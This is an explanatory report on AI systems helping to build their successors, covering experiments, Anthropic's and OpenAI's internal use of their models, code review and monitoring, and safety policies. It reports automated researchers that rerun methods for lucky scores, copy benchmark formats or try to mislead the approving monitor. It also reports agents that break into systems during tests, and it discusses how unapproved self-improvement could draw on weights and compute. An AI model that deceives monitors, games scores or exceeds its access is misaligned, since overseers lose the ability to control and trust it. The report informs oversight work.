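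In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) used failures on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on logs from 497,056 machine learning programs to predict a program's output without running it. They kept the failed runs because a model trained only on successful ones is least accurate on faulty programs, where an agent most needs a warning. On new programs for the same tasks, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they tried. When the predictor's confidence is low, the system runs the program.

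Logs like these are better for spotting crashes than for measuring small improvements. The MLE-World predictor came within 5% of a program's real score 78.1% of the time, but guessing the task's usual score was that close 55.2% of the time. LM2LM's average gain on next-token models was only 1.28%, so a prediction could be within 5% of the real score and still fail to show whether such a change helped.

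Logs can also help a developer work out why something failed. In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one model read another's training attempts, including the failures, and write hints for the second model to use during training. With the hints removed, the second model's success rate on the household tasks in ALFWorld was then 7.2 percentage points higher. But when the researchers used new hints without testing them first, the success rate fell by 14.1 points.

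People can misread even matched runs if they ignore the starting point. Wang and colleagues describe a change to Muon, an optimiser, that had usually helped other models. A simple statistical method that looked for similar changes in the records predicted that it would improve NanoChat by 0.018 bits per byte. Instead, it made NanoChat worse by 0.036, because NanoChat already used Muon and the change had a different effect there.

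These records take a lot of computing to produce. The 2,653 experiments used 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping experiments that didn't improve anything, and warn that the value of such data could increase the advantage of organisations with large archives. Si and colleagues publicly released the records of their ideas and results. But a company that constantly trains models produces more of these records than a university could afford to, and has little reason to publish them.

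### From improving other models to improving itself

Skills learned from these experiments could transfer to self-modification, because the two tasks share many of the same skills and much of the same code. Large and small language models both need an optimiser, a learning-rate schedule and some arrangement of layers. A proposer that has learned to adjust these for a small model could write the same kind of proposal for its own successor, even without knowing that the new model was in any sense itself.

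Some evidence also suggests that knowledge carries over between models. LM2LM helped the Qwen3 models without being trained on them. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 records from four pretraining setups and asked about a fifth, its average score rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But all of those models were small, so these results support transfer between designs much more than between sizes.

LM2LM's held-out targets had between 115 million and 486 million weights, while the proposer had 27 billion. A change that helps a small model after a short training run may do nothing for a large one, or make its training unstable. Si and colleagues warn that their best ideas might not work at larger scales.

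Testing a proposal at full size would be expensive. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, or 540 billion tokens for a model with 27 billion weights. That would take about 3,750 times as much computation as the 45-hour run, or roughly 170,000 GPU-hours. At the same price, one run would cost about \$2.4 million, and the 200 real runs that LM2LM used would cost about \$480 million. Developers would have to do most of the training on small experiments and save the large runs for a few promising proposals.

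Feedback would be slow as well. LM2LM's proposer could learn from thousands of predictions in one training run because each prediction needed only one call to GPT-6 Sol. If the proposer were rewarded only for the quality of its successor, it would get no reward until that model finished training. A developer might also combine dozens of changes in one successor, so the final score wouldn't show which ones had helped.

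LM2LM also leaves out much of the work of building a successor. The proposer can't change the data, the model size or the training budget, and GPT-6 Astra does the programming. To improve the next model, a model would need to be better at research, and a lower validation loss doesn't guarantee that. Lin and colleagues present the work as a possible step towards recursive self-improvement, but acknowledge that they tested individual proposals, not whole research projects.

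Testing self-improvement on the later stages of training would be much cheaper. The reinforcement learning in LM2LM cost about \$16,000. A developer could let the trained proposer edit the code for that stage, train a fresh copy of Qwen3.8-27B with the new code, and check whether the copy writes better proposals. Repeating the full held-out test would take up to 312 real runs, or roughly another \$60,000 at the average cost of the recorded experiments. A developer could afford to test a few edits this way, but using the results to reward thousands of edits would be slow and expensive.

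Si and colleagues came close to this. They used GRPO to train a model to suggest improvements to GRPO, and their separate search found a version that worked much better on the small maths model. They didn't use that version to train the model that makes the suggestions. Doing so would have shown whether an improvement found on another model also helps the suggesting model.

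## What access developers give models to their own code and weights

Anthropic and OpenAI already let their models write much of the code for their products and research, including some of the code used to build the next model. People still set the research priorities and decide which models to train and release. The table shows what the two companies have described publicly.

| Part | Can models read it and propose changes? | What has to happen before a change takes effect? |
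|---|---|---|
| Harness | Yes. Claude writes most of the code for Claude Code, the harness it runs in | Anthropic merges the change and releases a new version |
| Training code | Yes, at both companies | The company merges the change, and people decide to train a model with it |
| Weights | Neither company describes a model editing its own. In experiments, models have trained other models | A separate program tests the trained model, and people decide whether to use it |

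### The harness

Claude Code is the program that runs Claude as a coding agent. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, and Boris Cherny, who leads the product, said that AI wrote all of his own code.

The clearest everyday case of an AI rewriting its own code is when an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to fix the tool Claude uses to edit files. Once Anthropic releases the fix as an ordinary software update, every later session has the better tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine also changed its own code without altering the model's weights, but it tested and kept its new versions automatically, whereas engineers direct the work at Anthropic.

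People now review fewer of the agent's individual actions. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic planned to make "auto mode" the default for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team subscribers from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier sorts actions into safe and unsafe and approves most of them without asking the user.

### The code behind the next model

The best-known figure covers all of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Merging code means adding it to the shared version that everyone works from.

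The 80% figure is the share of merged lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and some of the other lines came from automatic tools rather than people. But the share of lines is a poor measure of the share of work, because a line that sets the learning rate counts the same as a routine line, even though it could ruin a training run.

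Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how slow the original program is and don't translate into faster training of real models.

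Claude works on real training jobs too. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of them, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause, which took about two hours instead of two or three days.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work at AL5.

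To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore reporting on itself and using its own product as the judge. If the assigned levels are consistently too high, the 26% is probably too high as well, but that would less easily explain the whole rise. Outsiders can't easily check either number. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

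OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, although a day of an agent's running time isn't necessarily worth a day of a researcher's.

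Over six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions.

### How this differs from a model changing itself

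Suppose Claude fixes a program that prepares training data. A reviewer checks the fix, an engineer merges it, and some months later the company trains a new model on the data. The Claude that wrote the fix is unchanged, and customers may have stopped using it by then.

The delay lets people stop a bad change by rejecting the code, not starting the training run, or not releasing the model. If a model could change its own weights while it worked, people might have to judge the change after it had altered the model's behaviour.

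The distinction is less clear when a model helps with an ongoing training run. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its staff had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. An early version can therefore affect the weights of the finished one. Most people would call both versions the same model, so this is about as close to self-modification as anything companies have publicly described in their ordinary work. But people still ran the training and decided what to do with the early version's advice.

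### Who checks the work

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai.

People can't read all the new code themselves. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800, and Claude would have written about 640 of them if its share of that engineer's code matched its share across the company.

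This creates pressure to let models approve more code changes. A Claude reviewer is much faster than a person, but it may share the blind spots of the Claude that wrote the code. If both misunderstand how a change affects training, the review won't help much.

According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another monitor looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses things, and the figures don't show which.

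### When one model trains another

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic gave models much more freedom to train other models, though not themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes "automated alignment researchers", agents run with Claude Opus 4.8 that try to fix a specific fault in another model, such as sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents worked on ten such faults in openly available models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

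Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent could read the research literature and the other agents' results, then write a program that trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. The agent could choose the training method and data, but it couldn't use test questions, copy answers from itself or another leading model, or have a larger model generate the data. Before the program ran, a Claude monitor read the code to check that it followed these rules.

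A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agent never saw. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. If the model failed to improve on even one benchmark, its score was zero.

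The leading method for each fault also improved the target model on a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. In a summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

The agents' methods also beat the proposals of 28 human safety researchers on the seven faults the researchers addressed. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while an agent's best result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

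The damage to other abilities is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But with tests of 200 to 300 questions, a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear. The best methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten faults, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, a loss that a user could easily notice.

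A second experiment came closer to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. To keep the experiment cheap and fast, the researchers let Sonnet 5 write the training data but not the method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

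This is a striking result for so little data. But the score came from Petri, a tool in which one model tests another through simulated conversations, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising its solutions for that score. In the main experiment, by contrast, the researchers had kept Petri back as a final test. They also didn't check whether the improvement would survive extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

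The agent's own weights did not change in any of these experiments. The study used the scores only to guide the search, not to train the automated researchers.

### Cheating by the automated researchers

After the runs, Claude models searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some involved more than one kind:

- In 26 cases, the agent ran the same method again in the hope that luck would produce a higher score.
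- In 10, it made training data that copied the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and that one was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the 39 was the method the researchers finally reported.

The safeguards seem to have worked well in this study, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that one set of Claude models found in another. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal what it is doing, but Anthropic acknowledges that future models may not. A model could also learn to hide its reasoning if training rewarded it for cheating attempts the monitor missed.

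### Reasons to grant or refuse access

Speed is the main reason to give models access to code. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A company that denied its models access to its own code would lose help that its competitors still had.

Code is also fairly safe to let a model change. An engineer can see exactly which lines differ, run the tests and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Restoring the old version works best for a harness, where it undoes the change at once. It doesn't repair a model already trained with faulty training code, so a mistake that nobody notices for a month could waste an expensive training run.

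The case for giving a model access to its own weights is much weaker. People can't review a change to the weights by reading it, and its effects are hard to predict. For example, one of the smaller models that Fan and colleagues tested lowered its own accuracy to zero. A developer could keep a backup but would still have to discover that the new version had a problem.

Weights are also what a thief would most want, because anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. An agent that can read the file and reach the internet is a security risk, whether it acts on its own initiative or an outsider tricks it. An AI agent inside the company is a new kind of insider, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's main safety policy, notes that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders.

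Companies don't always control this access as well as they intend to. Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake gave them internet access. No model stole weights or changed itself in these cases, but they are a reason to doubt that an agent will stay within the limits its developer intends.

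Reward hacking is another risk when an agent can change both a system and its test. Developers can reduce this risk by running the test on a separate machine, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did. This is harder in a company's ordinary work, where agents also help write the tests.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic limits the help that Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, gives with building frontier AI models. This seems to be a restriction on the product that customers use, not a ban on self-improvement. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, an issue of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 but not of its companion model, Mythos 5.

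Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and work with agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). They also use Model 2, a stronger model the company has no plan to release. So the restriction probably doesn't stop Claude from working on its successors inside the company, although Anthropic may have other controls there. The restriction is presumably meant to limit what outsiders can build with Claude.

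### Whether withholding the code would prevent self-improvement

Some people argue that it hardly matters whether an AI can see its own source code, because a capable enough AI could write the code itself. This is basically right for a harness. A simple harness is a short program with a few tools and a loop that calls the model, and current models have read and written many programs like it.

The argument is less convincing for training code. A capable model could probably write a working training program, since researchers have published many of them, but running it takes a lot of computing power. One full-size run for a model with 27 billion weights would cost about \$2.4 million, by the rough estimate for LM2LM's proposer, and the largest models cost far more. The AI would also need training data and somewhere to run the program for weeks without anybody stopping it.

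Rewriting the code wouldn't recreate the weights. A new training run starts from random numbers, so an AI without its existing weights would have to pay for all of that training again. If it could copy the weights, it could make small changes for very little money. Developers who want to prevent unapproved self-improvement should therefore worry more about access to weights and computing power than about keeping their code secret.

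This reply depends on developers keeping control of both the code and the weights. Agents that do AI research need permission to use large computing clusters. Developers then have to control which experiments the agents run, and they can't do that simply by withholding a file.

### Safety policies and pauses

Developers' safety policies mostly deal with how capable a model is and how fast research is moving, not with which files a model may edit. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made AI self-improvement a separate risk category. A model would reach the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It would reach "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, or if it sped up progress between model generations to about five times the 2024 rate for several months. OpenAI committed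 to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Models can write a great deal of training code without reaching the Critical level.

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports instead of relying only on fixed thresholds. In its February 2026 report, it argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed this part of the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a survey on how staff used the models. It also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and reported signs that models were getting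 better at automated research.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in summer 2026 because agents had broken into computer systems, not because agents had improved themselves. OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure as part of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its own incidents.

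Restricting work on the most dangerous model may make research safer without slowing it much. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

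Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that pausing alone would achieve much less. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that the company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to employees'. This would give them a better way to check figures such as the 26%.

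Little law deals specifically with self-modification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. This covers some of the possible harm from an AI that works on its successor, but doesn't forbid the work. OpenAI has called for a requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and plans to keep publishing its own figures in the meantime.
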